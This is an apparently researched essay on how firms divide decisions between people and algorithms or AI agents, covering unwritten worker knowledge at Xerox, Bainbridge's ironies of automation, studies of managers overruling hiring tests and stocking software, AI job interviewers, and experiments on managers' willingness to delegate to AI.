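| Nobody has bothered | The correction-fluid trick | Paid time to write it down |
| It changes too fast | The misleading error code on the new board | Frequent updates |
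| Its holder gains by keeping it | Private solutions that put one team ahead of others | Credit for sharing, or protection from its consequences |

Workers can have good reason not to write down what they know, even when the firm would benefit. At one French workshop, a technician heard a colleague's story and said it would have saved him five hours the week before. If a tip takes an hour to write and saves ten colleagues five hours each, the company gains 49 hours, but the writer loses one. Xerox nevertheless expected technicians to write and check tips on top of their usual work.

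A recorded solution can go out of date or may not reach the people who need it. In Canada, technicians had to download new tips to their laptops, and two months after the launch about 40% rarely or never did.

### Hiding knowledge, and hiding automation

Xerox technicians in France first told a visiting researcher that they followed the manual strictly. When they learned that he wasn't from management, they showed him their notes. Xerox equated good service with uniform service, so private notes looked like disobedience. One technician kept an unmarked manual for inspectors and used a separate "cheat sheet" for repairs.

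These technicians hid their notes from managers but shared them with newer colleagues. Others worried about sharing outside their work group, because the company compared groups' performance and their group might lose its lead. A promise not to punish departures from the manual would reassure the technicians who hid notes from managers, but not those worried about losing their group's lead.

Some technicians had learned from experience to be careful about sharing their ideas. One veteran phoned in a better way to install a machine and heard nothing for six months. Then he saw his idea in a company bulletin, credited to the person who had taken the call, and he never submitted another. In Colorado, technicians welcomed two-way radios on condition that managers couldn't listen in. The radios helped them with diagnosis and spare parts, and headquarters concluded that it could employ fewer technicians.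 Workers have good reason to hide a time-saving method if they expect it to lead to job cuts.

Workers may also hide whether they use a technology. Some technicians in Minneapolis took the Eureka software without permission and used it before Xerox had introduced it there. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge mentions an automated plant where operators switched the process to manual at night unless managers were present. A company survey would have missed the use of Eureka in Minneapolis and overstated the use of automation at the plant.

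Workers can easily hide the effort that AI saves them. *Why Software Automation Is Hard* (2026), a programmer's post, suggests that people who work mainly to pay the bills may use AI to produce the same output with less effort. Their employer would then see no rise in output despite widespread adoption, and wouldn't see the adoption either if workers kept quiet about it. The post gives no measurements, and output would also stay flat if the AI didn't help.

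Companies now have more reason to ask for this knowledge. *Why Your AI Strategy May Be Failing*, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of an article by two of its staff and a Microsoft executive, advises firms to treat expert judgment as "a codified asset rather than a protected credential". That may be good for the firm, but the credential protects the expert's job. In France, technicians contributed tips to Eureka without being paid. They asked for their names on the tips instead, because they thought payment would encourage quantity over quality. Eureka's designers had also taken care not to threaten anyone's job. Recognition may not be enough to persuade clerks to contribute if they think they are training their replacement.

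### Taking away the easy part

Bainbridge studied what happens to the people who remain after automation, mainly in industrial control rooms, with some examples from aircraft. Designers leave the operator with whatever they couldn't work out how to automate. The operator has to watch the machinery and take over when it fails.

When an operator has to take over by hand, something has usually gone wrong, so he needs more skill than usual, but he has had less practice. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. Bainbridge argues that an experienced operator who has only watched for a long time may become inexperienced again. He also lacks a feel for what the process is doing when he takes over. Operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get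 that feel, and nobody has that much time in an emergency.

Even highly motivated people also can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Requiring them to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a computer decides faster than a person can, using more information, the person can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. This resembles the rubber-stamping in Aghion and Tirole's model, except that their principal could investigate if she made the effort, and Bainbridge's operator often can't.

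The same division of labour could arise in accounts payable. Suppose that 900 of a department's 1,000 monthly invoices take two minutes each and the other 100 take half an hour each. Software that handles the 900 easy ones processes 90% of the invoices but saves only 30 of the clerks' 80 hours, or 37.5% of the work. A manager who cut staff by 90% would have far too few people for the remaining 50 hours of work.

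Those people would also be answering harder questions, and new clerks wouldn't have learned what a normal invoice looks like by handling hundreds of them. This problem may take years to appear. Bainbridge noted a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations wouldn't have. A trial in which experienced clerks supervise an AI agent could therefore make the arrangement look safer than it will be once those clerks retire.

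One of her remedies was to let operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. The accounts-payable department could give its clerks 5% of the easy invoices, which would take 90 minutes a month. Marx and colleagues similarly propose that AI systems occasionally give people tasks that the systems could do themselves.

Office workers usually have more time than control room operators. A clerk can usually spend an afternoon on a difficult invoice, so losing fast manual skill matters less than losing knowledge. In *Why Software Automation Is Hard*, the programmer says that he and others have felt "brain fog" when they suddenly had to solve a problem without AI. This is a personal report, but it fits Bainbridge's argument that people retain this kind of knowledge by using it.

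### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, Information Age reports. The bot sorted incoming calls, according to iTnews (*CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*). In August the bank reversed its decision. It told the trade publication HRD that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs were not redundant (*CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*). It apologised to the employees and let them stay, move to another job in the bank or leave.

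The statement doesn't identify the work the bank had overlooked. The bank had said the bot reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure*. People Matters reports that the Finance Sector Union said calls were rising, and pointed to requests for overtime and team leaders answering phones.

Even the bank's figure seems too small to justify the cuts on its own. Divided among 45 people working five days a week, 2,000 calls a week is about nine per person per day, which would fill a 7.5-hour day only if each call took 50 minutes. The bank may have had other reasons for the cuts, but if the union was right, the bank misjudged the amount of work rather than missed some hidden skill. The bot may also have handled the short calls and left the long ones to staff, as Bainbridge's argument would suggest, though neither side said so.

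Political pressure may have mattered too, because the union had taken the dispute to a workplace tribunal. The union's national secretary warned in American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure* that the fight over replacing people with machines was "far from over".

Xerox's earlier reversal is better evidence about unwritten knowledge. According to Brand, the company soon dropped its plan to hire less skilled technicians but kept the manuals it had written for them. Orr's research shows what that plan had left out.

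### Whether AI agents can recover what is missing

An AI agent can read far more of a company's records than any manager could. *Why Software Automation Is Hard* suggests that agents may eventually take in a firm's code and the whole history of its messages and documents, and so learn why people made past decisions. But the post also explains that this would be difficult, because programmers know things the records may lack. They know which code caused a disaster whenever somebody changed it, and which change would start an argument with another team. They may have made other decisions in a meeting that nobody recorded. An experienced worker could write millions of words and still leave out knowledge that comes to mind only when a task calls for it.

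How much missing knowledge an AI agent could recover probably depends on why it is missing. If nobody has bothered to write it down, messages and recordings could help a great deal. The technician's story about the two error codes, for example, contained everything a colleague needed. If someone had recorded it, a current AI model could probably have turned it into a tip, which Eureka's editors had to do by hand. The model could also keep the tips up to date without taking up the technicians' time.

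Records help less when people have a reason to hide what they know. The Colorado radios carried the sort of conversation that would be most useful to an AI agent, but the technicians had accepted them only because managers couldn't listen. They might have said much less on a recorded channel. Official records can also be wrong. Marx and colleagues warn that written accounts of a process may differ greatly from what people do, and that documents often don't let an AI system trace the reasons for a decision. At Xerox, an AI agent that relied on the manuals and on what technicians told inspectors would have wrongly concluded that everyone followed the procedures.

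The Harvard summary describes a professional-services firm, operating in more than 170 countries, that had dozens of versions of supposedly the same process. Some may exist because local law requires them, and others out of habit. A record of each step won't necessarily show which. The summary recommends asking whether a process would exist at all if the company were starting today with AI agents. If not, much of the knowledge behind it may no longer be needed, as when Ford eliminated the invoice. But somebody still has to check that an odd local step wasn't there to prevent a costly mistake.

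Neither the programmer's post nor the paper by Marx and colleagues tests how much unwritten knowledge an AI agent can recover from a company's records. A company could test this by giving an agent all its accounts-payable records up to a certain date and having it handle the next month's exceptions. It could then compare the agent's decisions with those of an experienced clerk and those of a capable newcomer given the same records. If the newcomer did well and the agent did badly, the records would be adequate and the problem would be the agent. If both did much worse than the experienced clerk, the records would probably lack something important.

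Marx and colleagues suggest that an AI system should reduce its authority when it lacks knowledge it needs, and ask a person for what is missing. A company could start with invoices, letting an AI agent pay the ones it understands and send the rest to a clerk with a specific question. Each answer would add to the written record. But the clerk would know that every good answer makes the next question less likely, so the company would have to give her a reason to keep answering well.

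## Company records of managers overruling algorithms

If employees have information the software lacks, their decisions should turn out better than its recommendations when the two differ. A company can check this if it records the recommendation, the decision and the result. Researchers have studied such records from hiring and retail stocking, where firms had a working algorithm and had to choose whether employees could overrule it. Studies of airline pricing and job interviews show other ways to divide a decision between people and software.

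### Job tests and the managers who overruled them

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms hiring for the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test of skills and personality that rated each applicant green, yellow or red. They encouraged hiring managers to consider the rating but still let them hire whomever they preferred.

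The main measure of a good hire was how long the person stayed. Turnover was expensive because new workers spent their first weeks in paid training, and the median worker left after 99 days. The test helped predict who would stay. Among workers who had left by the end of the study, greens had lasted 12 days longer than yellows on average, and yellows 18 days longer than reds. The firms introduced the test at different locations at different times, and Hoffman and colleagues used these differences in timing to estimate that the test lengthened jobs by about a quarter.

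Suppose a manager hires an applicant who scored yellow on the test and turns down one who scored green. She may have learned in the interview that the yellow applicant lives nearby and wants to stay for years. Or she may simply have liked him, or have too much faith in her own judgment of people. Her employer can't tell which from a single hire, but it can look for a pattern over many. If managers overrule the test only when they know something useful, those who overrule it more often should make better hires. If their hires leave sooner, bias or error must explain at least some of the overruling.

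The researchers measured overruling by counting every pair in which a manager hired one applicant and passed over another with a better rating. They divided this count by the largest number of such pairs the manager could have produced from the same applicants. For example, if ten greens and five yellows apply for four jobs, a manager who hires three greens and one yellow has passed over seven greens for that yellow, which makes seven pairs. Hiring four yellows would have made 40 pairs, so her rate is 7/40, or 17.5%. The average rate in the study, which covered 91,000 hires and 445 managers, was 22%.

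When managers overruled the hiring test more often, their hires left sooner. Among managers at the same location who faced similar applicants, those with an overruling rate one standard deviation higher had hires who stayed about 6% less time, or roughly six days less on a 99-day job. Locations with more overruling also gained less from the test. It increased the time hires stayed by about 26% at locations with an average overruling rate, but by only about 9% at locations with a rate one standard deviation higher.

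The frequent overrulers' hires did not appear to produce more per hour at the six firms that recorded hourly output for some of their workers. So there was no evidence that these managers had accepted shorter stays in return for faster workers.

A more serious problem is that the data show who was hired but not who received an offer. If every green applicant turns the job down, a manager who then hires a yellow one appears to have overruled the test. However, the result also held where there were at least as many green applicants as jobs, which makes this explanation less likely. The researchers also looked at applicants who were passed over but got a job at the same workplace in a later month. Greens in this group stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, but only 4% longer than the yellows, a difference that could be due to chance. This comparison may make the test look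 better than it is, because it leaves out applicants who were never hired, and they may have been worse.

The study doesn't establish that the firms should have banned overruling, because it didn't randomly remove anyone's discretion, and managers who overrule the test only occasionally may have good reasons when they do. The best remedy also depends on why managers overrule. Paying managers according to how long their hires stay would discourage them from choosing people they merely like, but managers who misjudge applicants need to find out what happened to the people they hired before. The managers in this study generally didn't supervise their hires, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

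### Merchants and car parts

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) describes how a car-parts retailer tested its merchants' judgment. The retailer's software flagged products for removal from particular stores, but merchants could keep them. For each of about 4,400 products, the retailer followed the software in a randomly chosen 15% of stores and the merchants in the rest. On average, the merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

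Overrides raised profits on products whose sales were still growing and lowered them on mature and declining products. The software has little sales data on a new part, but a merchant may know that the cars that use it are only now getting old enough to need it. The retailer would probably have earned more by letting merchants override the software only on growing products than by always following either the merchants or the software.

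A later experiment at a spare-parts chain had the opposite average result. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele compared full automation with letting merchants change the sales forecast that a stocking algorithm used. The merchants' adjustments raised profits by 4.92%.

The researchers also checked whether the merchants knew something that the algorithm didn't. An adjustment helps if it tends to go down when the algorithm's forecast is too high and up when it is too low. But every adjustment also brings in some noise of the merchant's own. Variance measures how widely a set of numbers is spread, and covariance measures how far two sets move together. The effect on the spread of forecast errors is:

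change in variance of errors = variance of adjustments + 2 × covariance of adjustments with the algorithm's errors

Adjustments make forecasts less noisy only if their covariance with the algorithm's errors is negative and larger in magnitude than half the variance of the adjustments. In the experiment, the variance of the adjustments was about 2,361 and the covariance about −2,065. The merchants removed much more noise than they added, reducing the variance of the errors by about 1,768. Their average adjustment was close to zero, so they weren't just correcting forecasts that were consistently too high or too low.

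Kesavan and colleagues attribute this to merchants' private knowledge, but some of it may have a simpler explanation. A merchant could also reduce the errors by moving the algorithm's most extreme forecasts towards an ordinary figure, without knowing anything special about the product. The adjustments were useful either way, but a firm could program the second kind into the software.

When merchants adjusted the forecasts, 97% of the total benefit came from the fifth of products with the highest gross margins, and the adjustments reduced profits on some of the lower-margin products. Yet merchants adjusted the forecasts for about 79% of established low-margin products, almost as often as for high-margin ones. If they had reviewed only the top fifth, the chain would have kept nearly all the benefit for much less work.

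Merchants did better with growing products in both experiments, so the opposite average results are less contradictory than they look. The merchants also had different roles. In the first experiment they made the final decision on whether a product stayed in the store, and in the second they supplied a number that the algorithm used to calculate the stock. The second role may make better use of what merchants know, but neither experiment compared the two roles on the same decision.

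Results from other companies are mixed too. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that human adjustments typically improved accuracy for just over half of products. Upward adjustments were more likely to reduce accuracy, while downward ones usually improved it, especially when they were large.

### An airline whose departments feed one pricing rule

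People can also influence an algorithm through the inputs they give it. *Organizational Structure and Pricing* (Hortaçsu, Natan and colleagues, 2024) studies a large US airline that calculates prices with a rule called Expected Marginal Seat Revenue. The airline's network planning, pricing and revenue management departments supply the inputs.

This kind of rule compares selling a seat cheaply today with holding it for a customer who may pay more later. If today's fare is $200 and the later fare would be $500, the airline should hold the seat when the chance of selling it later is above 40%. A department that supplies the fares or the demand forecast can therefore change what passengers pay without overriding anything, so its influence would not appear in a log of overrides.

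Hortaçsu and colleagues found that the airline's prices are better explained by separate departments each choosing its own input to the pricing rule than by a single decision-maker. The departments all want the airline to make money, but given how the rule works and what the others are doing, each does best by supplying a biased input.

An early version of *Organizational Structure and Pricing* estimated that correcting one team's biases would change little, while coordinating all the teams would raise prices and revenue. This is another example of linked changes that help only when a firm makes them together. The reason may be that one team's errors offset another's. For example, if the demand forecast is too high, the rule holds back too many seats for late customers, and the department that sets fares might lower them to fill the planes. Correcting only the forecast would then leave fares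 too low.

These estimates come from a statistical model of how customers respond to prices, because the airline didn't reorganise its departments. The same model suggests that coordination would increase the loss to society from people not taking trips they would have valued at more than the cost. Coordination could therefore leave the public worse off even though the airline would gain.

### AI interviewers and human recruiters

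An AI that interviews job applicants by phone is the closest of these cases to a modern AI agent. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested it with PSG Global Solutions, a company that recruits customer service workers in the Philippines for large American and European clients. The AI followed the same interview guide as the human recruiters and could ask its own follow-up questions. A recruiter always reviewed the interview and a standardised test before deciding whether to make an offer.

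The company received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025, of which 67,056 were eligible. It randomly assigned 40,103 of the eligible applicants to the AI, 13,557 to human interviewers, and 13,396 to a group that could choose between them. Of those who made a choice, 78% chose the AI.

| Share of all applicants who | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
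| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Were still employed a month after starting | 4.62% | 5.42% |

Among applicants who accepted an offer, 60% of those interviewed by AI were still employed after a month, compared with 57% of those interviewed by a human. This suggests that recruiters, who scored the AI interviews higher than their own, were not simply being more lenient, since lower standards should have led to worse hires. In a revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the new workers were no less productive. They attribute the better results to more consistent interviews, which still adapted to each applicant. In the transcripts from the 2025 version, the AI covered a median of nine topics and the recruiters five.

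The company's recruiters had not expected this. In a survey, 61% predicted that AI interviews would be of lower quality, only 15% predicted more offers, and 12% thought AI would generally be good for them. An owner who relied on their advice might well have rejected the AI, as some owners in Sialkot rejected the new die on their cutters' advice. The recruiters may have been protecting their jobs, but they may also have believed what they said.

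The recruiters kept the right to decide, and they gave the interview score less weight when the AI had done the interviewing. When the score was one standard deviation higher, the chance of an offer rose by about 7 percentage points after an AI interview, compared with 10 points after a recruiter's interview. Recruiters also gave the language test slightly more weight after AI interviews. An AI that asks the questions could gain real authority over who gets hired, but these recruiters limited that authority by relying more on information that didn't come from the AI.

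The experiment can't show whether this improved their decisions, because recruiters decided in every group. To find out, the company would have needed another group in which a fixed rule used the interview and test scores to decide who got offers.

Keeping the recruiters' sign-off slowed things down. Among people who applied remotely and were eventually hired, the AI made first contact sooner than recruiters did. But the median wait from first contact to an offer was 6.7 days with the AI, compared with 2.6 days when a recruiter did the interview. The whole process took a median of 22 days with the AI and 19 without it, though that difference could be chance. Speed matters in this market because good applicants often apply to several recruiting companies at once.

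AI interviews would also not save money in every case. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that a human interview costs about $2.48 where wages are low, as in the Philippines, and that an AI interview costs between $1.30 and $3.03. At those wages, the cheapest AI would recover a $10,000 set-up cost after about 8,500 interviews, and the most expensive one never would. These estimates leave out any extra time recruiters spend reviewing interviews they didn't conduct. Where wages are high and a human interview costs $6.37, even the most expensive AI would recover the set-up cost after about 3,000 interviews.

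*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, cautions that the study covers one provider, one labour market and one type of job. The AI had technical problems in 7% of interviews, and 5% of applicants refused to continue with it. Jabarian said in Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* that current voice AI probably suits high-volume, structured roles best. The paper discloses that he accepted an unpaid advisory position at PSG after the study ended.

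Adding an AI interview can also change which applicants remain in the hiring process. In *Better Together* (2025), a separate set of experiments, about a quarter of the applicants invited to a 30-to-40-minute AI interview completed it. Those who did may have wanted the job more, so a company could credit the AI's questions with an improvement that came from the applicants' persistence.

### Where people kept the last word

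| Decision | The algorithm's part | People's part | Did people's part help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to hire after a job test | Rates applicants | Choose freely | Those who overruled it more made worse hires |
| Which car parts to remove from stores | Recommends removals | May keep a part | No on average, but yes for growing products |
| How many spare parts to stock | Forecasts sales and works out the stock | May change the forecast | Yes, mostly for high-margin products |
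| What to charge for a flight | Calculates the price | Supply the inputs | Correcting one team's bias alone would change little |
| Whom to hire after an AI interview | Conducts the interview | Make the decision | Not tested |

Firms were more willing to let algorithms set prices and stock levels than make hiring decisions. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues report that algorithms set the prices of most products at Zalando, a large European online retailer, while managers monitor and can override them. This is close to "acts unless stopped" on the ladder for invoices. In all the hiring studies, including *Better Together*, people made the final choice. A wrong price is usually easy to change the next day, while a bad hire wastes weeks of training, but the studies don't establish that this is why firms treated the decisions differently.

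Accuracy alone doesn't explain who made the final decision. Firms let hiring managers overrule the job test freely, although the managers who overruled it most made worse hires. The car-parts retailer let merchants override the software on mature products, where their overrides lost money. These firms may not have known which overrides made results worse until researchers analysed the records.

They may also have wanted protection against rare but expensive errors. *Believing in Analytics*, by Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, mentions pricing algorithms that listed a textbook at $23 million and thousands of products at £0.01, which cost some small vendors up to £100,000. Average results over a few months may not include such a failure, so they can understate the value of having somebody in charge. But a company could prevent these errors without having a person approve every price, by setting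 upper and lower limits and sending only the prices outside them to a manager.

Apart from the AI interviewer, these systems made narrow predictions or calculations, and in nearly every case the company could measure the result, such as whether a part sold or a new worker stayed. An AI agent in accounts payable may write to a supplier, correct a record and then pay, and the company would have to judge the whole sequence. The company can count duplicate payments once somebody finds them, but it would have more trouble noticing that a supplier had stopped offering good terms after a badly worded message.

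For routine payments, the company could copy the car-parts retailer by following the AI agent's recommendation in a random 15% of the cases where a clerk disagrees, then comparing the error rate with that of the other 85%. That would be reckless for changes to a supplier's bank details, because a single mistake could send a large payment to a thief. The company would have to test the clerks' judgment on old or invented cases instead, and those may not cover new kinds of fraud.

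## Experiments on managers' and founders' willingness to delegate to AI

Companies can record overrides of an algorithm only after someone has agreed to install it, so these records don't cover managers who turned one down. Researchers have therefore used survey experiments to ask managers and founders whether they would adopt an algorithm.

### How managers respond to news of job losses

Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025), in *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, surveyed about 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain. Each manager watched one of three videos, chosen at random, of about two minutes each. The comparison video listed the main AI companies. The second presented research on productivity, such as a finding that programmers with an AI assistant finished coding tasks 56% faster. The third was about job losses and cited a 13% relative fall in employment among young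 workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, and a forecast by Ford's chief executive that AI would replace over half of America's white-collar jobs.

The managers then said how likely they were to adopt more AI in their teams over the next year, whether they would argue for it, and how they would change their headcount if they had the authority. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, relative to the managers who saw the list of companies.

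| Outcome | Job-loss video | Productivity video |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to adopt AI | −0.43 | +0.03 |
| Willingness to argue for AI | −0.46 | +0.11 |
| Headcount they would choose | −0.21 | −0.08 |
| Willingness to argue for hiring and against layoffs | 0.00 | −0.07 |

About two-thirds of managers who watched the job-loss video were less inclined to adopt AI than the average manager in the comparison group. The productivity video had little effect, perhaps because about 70% of managers already expected their teams to use more AI. It did make managers whose teams rarely used AI somewhat more willing to argue for it.

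The managers held back when shown evidence that AI can replace workers, whereas an owner who cares only about profit should see that evidence as a reason to buy AI. The managers' reaction is what one would expect if they act as gatekeepers with interests of their own. For example, a head of accounts payable who had seen the job-loss video might tell the finance director that the matching software isn't ready.

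But the job-loss video also made managers want fewer staff, and a manager who is protecting her department should want to keep them. Merritt and colleagues suggest that the video may have created general uncertainty. A manager who has just heard alarming news might put off both hiring and buying software. The drop in desired headcount came mainly from the American managers, while the drop in intentions to adopt AI was similar in both countries.

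The job-loss video made managers slightly more concerned about their employees' welfare, but adjusting for this concern reduced the estimated effect on adoption by only about 2%. Managers who saw the video also thought AI less beneficial and more risky, and these two changes account for about 70% of the drop in intentions to adopt it. That figure can't establish that the changes in belief caused the drop, because managers reported their beliefs after the video. Some may have turned against AI first and then rated its benefits lower.

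The video's wording is another possible explanation. It ended by warning that adopting AI "could displace certain roles within your team" and leave the people in them unemployed. Managers who were then asked whether they planned to adopt AI may have felt that a decent person would say no.

Merritt and colleagues didn't ask managers whether they feared for their own jobs. They could learn more about why managers object to AI by also asking them about AI for another department. A manager who only wanted to protect her own team should object less to AI for another department than for her own, while one who had come to see AI as risky should object about equally to both.

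### Approving a technology that shrinks one's own role

Das Narayandas and Shunyuan Zhang, of Harvard Business School, focus on what the approving manager stands to lose. They define "self-disruptive technologies" as ones that improve a firm's performance while eroding the authority, discretion or legitimacy of the role that has to approve them. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Manager's AI Dilemma* summarises their argument, which distinguishes three threats:

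- Role compression: the manager moves from deciding to monitoring.
- Control shift: an algorithm or a central analytics team takes over her decisions.
- Span erosion: she has less influence over people, budgets or processes.

If an AI agent settled most invoice exceptions, the head of accounts payable could end up monitoring the software instead of making decisions, and her department might shrink from twelve people to four. These changes could leave her worse off even if she kept her title and salary.

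She also doesn't have to refuse openly. In an interview for HCAMag's *Why employees fake AI adoption, and how you can win them over*, Narayandas and Zhang describe "symbolic adoption", in which people agree to use a technology and then avoid it. Narayandas recalls salespeople who wouldn't enter their data into early sales software because it might expose how they won deals. Xerox's technicians hid their private notes from managers for a similar reason.

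Narayandas says that when a technology threatens someone's identity, the reaction is "not an economic decision". Such a reaction is hard to distinguish from ordinary self-interest, because a manager with a smaller department may also earn less or be easier to dismiss. A firm could test for the difference by guaranteeing her pay and position and seeing whether she still resisted. The institute's summary presents the idea as a framework and gives no figures on how often people with the power to approve such technologies block them.

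The proposed remedy is for the firm to redefine the manager's role around harder judgments, let her override the system, present the technology as an aid, commit to moving people into new roles, and have a senior executive back the change. But if she used the override as badly as the hiring managers who most often overruled the job test, the firm might win her approval and then lose much of the benefit it expected from the technology.

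The manager may also face opposition from an analytics team that would take over her decisions. That team has reason to push for the technology, like the division that gains in *Internal Disagreement and Disruptive Technologies*.

### Founders with no boss to mislead

A startup's founder usually gets a large share of any savings and has no boss to mislead. If managers avoided delegating to AI only to protect their positions, founders should be willing to delegate whatever AI does well. Innessa Colaiacovo and Rembrand Koning examined this in *Delegating to AI* (2026), a study of 199 founders of North American technology startups.

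Colaiacovo (2025), in *The Hiring at Top Startups Study (2025)*, set out the questions in advance. Founders estimated how often generative AI could handle a customer-service inquiry at their firm at least as well as a skilled person. They then imagined the firm in eighteen months and gave the chance, from 0 to 100%, that they would delegate an inquiry to each of three arrangements:

| Who handles the inquiry | Average stated chance |
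|---|---|
| A person working with AI | 74% |
| A person alone | 42% |
| AI alone | 39% |

The answers add up to more than 100% because founders rated each arrangement separately. Their favourite, "a person working with AI", could mean an employee who asks AI for a first draft or one who approves hundreds of its replies without reading them, so we can't tell from this answer who would have real authority.

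Next, the founders read either optimistic or pessimistic information about AI's performance, all of it true, and could revise their answers. The optimistic version raised their estimates of AI's ability by about 5 percentage points more than the pessimistic one, and their willingness to delegate to AI alone by about 4 points more. Beliefs about performance evidently influence willingness to delegate, but they explained only a minority of the differences in willingness between founders. For example, two founders might both think that AI matches a skilled person half the time, but one gives a 20% chance of using it alone and the other 80%. Good news might raise both figures by 4 points, leaving the 60-point gap unchanged.

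Part of that gap may be a preference for control. But founders also differ in how much a bad reply would hurt their business, and the question about performance covered only how often AI matches a person. When AI handles an inquiry worse than a person would, a startup with ten large customers has more to lose than one with 10,000 small customers. Some of the gap is probably also noise, since people find it hard to put a percentage on an imagined decision.

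The founders who took part were probably more enthusiastic about AI than most employers. Colaiacovo planned to contact about 10,000 people, and two-thirds of the 199 startups offered a product or service that used generative AI. But other people also want to keep a person involved. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 American adults about 45 uses of AI in everyday life and work. They often wanted AI to do much of the work while a person oversaw it or had the final say.

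A founder who prefers "a person working with AI" may still employ fewer people. In *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026) found that startups whose tasks were more exposed to generative AI cut employment within two quarters of ChatGPT's release, mainly in junior and implementation jobs. *AI-Native Firms*, a working paper, reports that startups built around AI are 25% smaller than others of the same age and industry, and that the share of managers on their staff is roughly 15% lower. These figures show founders' staffing choices, but not whether the remaining employees check the AI's decisions.

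### Reviewing the work of an "AI employee"

How carefully people check an AI's work may depend on how the company describes the AI. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, and 23% said their company already listed AI agents on its organisation or workflow charts. The paper gives the example of an invented AI employee called Heath Ledger, which matches invoices to purchase orders and can schedule them for the next payment run. A human manager must still sign off before the company pays.

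In the experiment, 813 of the managers had 20 minutes to review five documents containing deliberate errors. Human resources managers checked job descriptions and finance managers checked budgets. The researchers attributed the same documents to an AI tool, to an AI employee called ALEX-3, or to a human employee called Alex.

On average, managers reviewed ALEX-3's drafts no differently from the AI tool's. The label made a difference only among managers whose companies already had AI agents on their charts:

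| Managers in companies with AI agents on the chart | Drafts by an AI tool | Drafts by an "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score, from 0 to 1 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Share of errors caught | 37% | 30% |
| Asked for another review when asking could cost them | 50% | 72% |
| Share of responsibility they gave themselves | 51% | 42% |
| Share of responsibility they gave the AI | 19% | 27% |

The share of errors caught fell by about 19%, and requests for another review rose by 44%. Wiles and colleagues describe the result as a 16% fall in error catching, but that figure is for the accuracy score, which also penalises false alarms.

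The extra requests were partly sensible. Managers earned a reward for requesting a second review if they had caught fewer than half the errors, and paid a penalty if they had caught most. The average manager caught far fewer than half, so more managers should have requested one. In these companies, the "AI employee" label also made managers' requests match their performance more closely. A company would still be paying a second reviewer to find errors that the first could have caught.

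These results come from a small group of about 190 people, or about 60 for each version of the drafts, if 23% of the managers who finished the experiment had AI agents on their company's chart. If the label had the same effect on accuracy in both kinds of company, a difference as large as the observed one would arise by chance about 3% of the time. That is only moderate evidence when a study looks at several outcomes. The result for review requests is less likely to be due to chance.

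Wiles and colleagues found no similar pattern when they divided the managers by company size, industry or their own use of AI. But companies choose whether to put AI agents on a chart, so the experiment can't establish that doing so makes managers check less carefully. The March 2026 draft is also preliminary.

The descriptions differed in experience as well as label: ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months, while the AI tool had only recently come into use. Some managers may have trusted ALEX-3 because it had more experience. However, the human Alex had also been on the team for six months, and managers in these companies showed no comparable drop in accuracy with his drafts.

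The managers also recommended how much authority their company should give AI. Calling the AI an employee made no difference to their answers, but attributing the drafts to a person did. In companies without AI agents on their charts, 41% of managers who had reviewed the AI tool's drafts favoured letting AI make at least some decisions without human intervention, and those who had reviewed Alex's drafts were 25 percentage points more likely to favour this. The errors were identical, so blaming them on AI may have made managers more cautious about it. If a company runs a trial, its managers could react the same way to an AI agent's mistakes, even if its clerks make just as many.

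Presentation also changed people's effort in another experiment, where the task was to make up for a teammate's shortfall. In *Perceived Teammate Identity and Cooperative Behavior in Hybrid Human–Artificial Agent Teams* (Getu, Ivanova-Stenzel and colleagues, 2026), participants put in about a third less of this extra effort when a teammate had human-like cues than when a label clearly identified it as artificial.

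### Keeping decisions that others would make better

People may be reluctant to delegate to AI because they dislike delegating to anyone. In *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025) ran two laboratory experiments, one on hiring and one on forecasting, in which participants could hand decisions to an AI or to another person and were paid based on the results. Participants delegated too little to both, even after learning that both performed better than they did, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI. In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) ran two experiments in which 5,639 people faced a moral decision with real consequences, and also found that people delegated more to AI than to a human.

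If this carries over to companies, a manager who likes to decide for herself may not delegate to AI even if it improves. She may already be refusing to delegate to capable subordinates.

*Choose Your Agent* (2026) offered participants in a negotiation several forms of AI help, and their preferred form did not perform best. Those who preferred an AI adviser gave reasons such as "I still have full control". But the instructions hadn't told participants how good the AI was, so some may have kept control because they didn't know whether to trust it. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf's participants had that information and still delegated too little, which makes it more plausible that people value control for its own sake.

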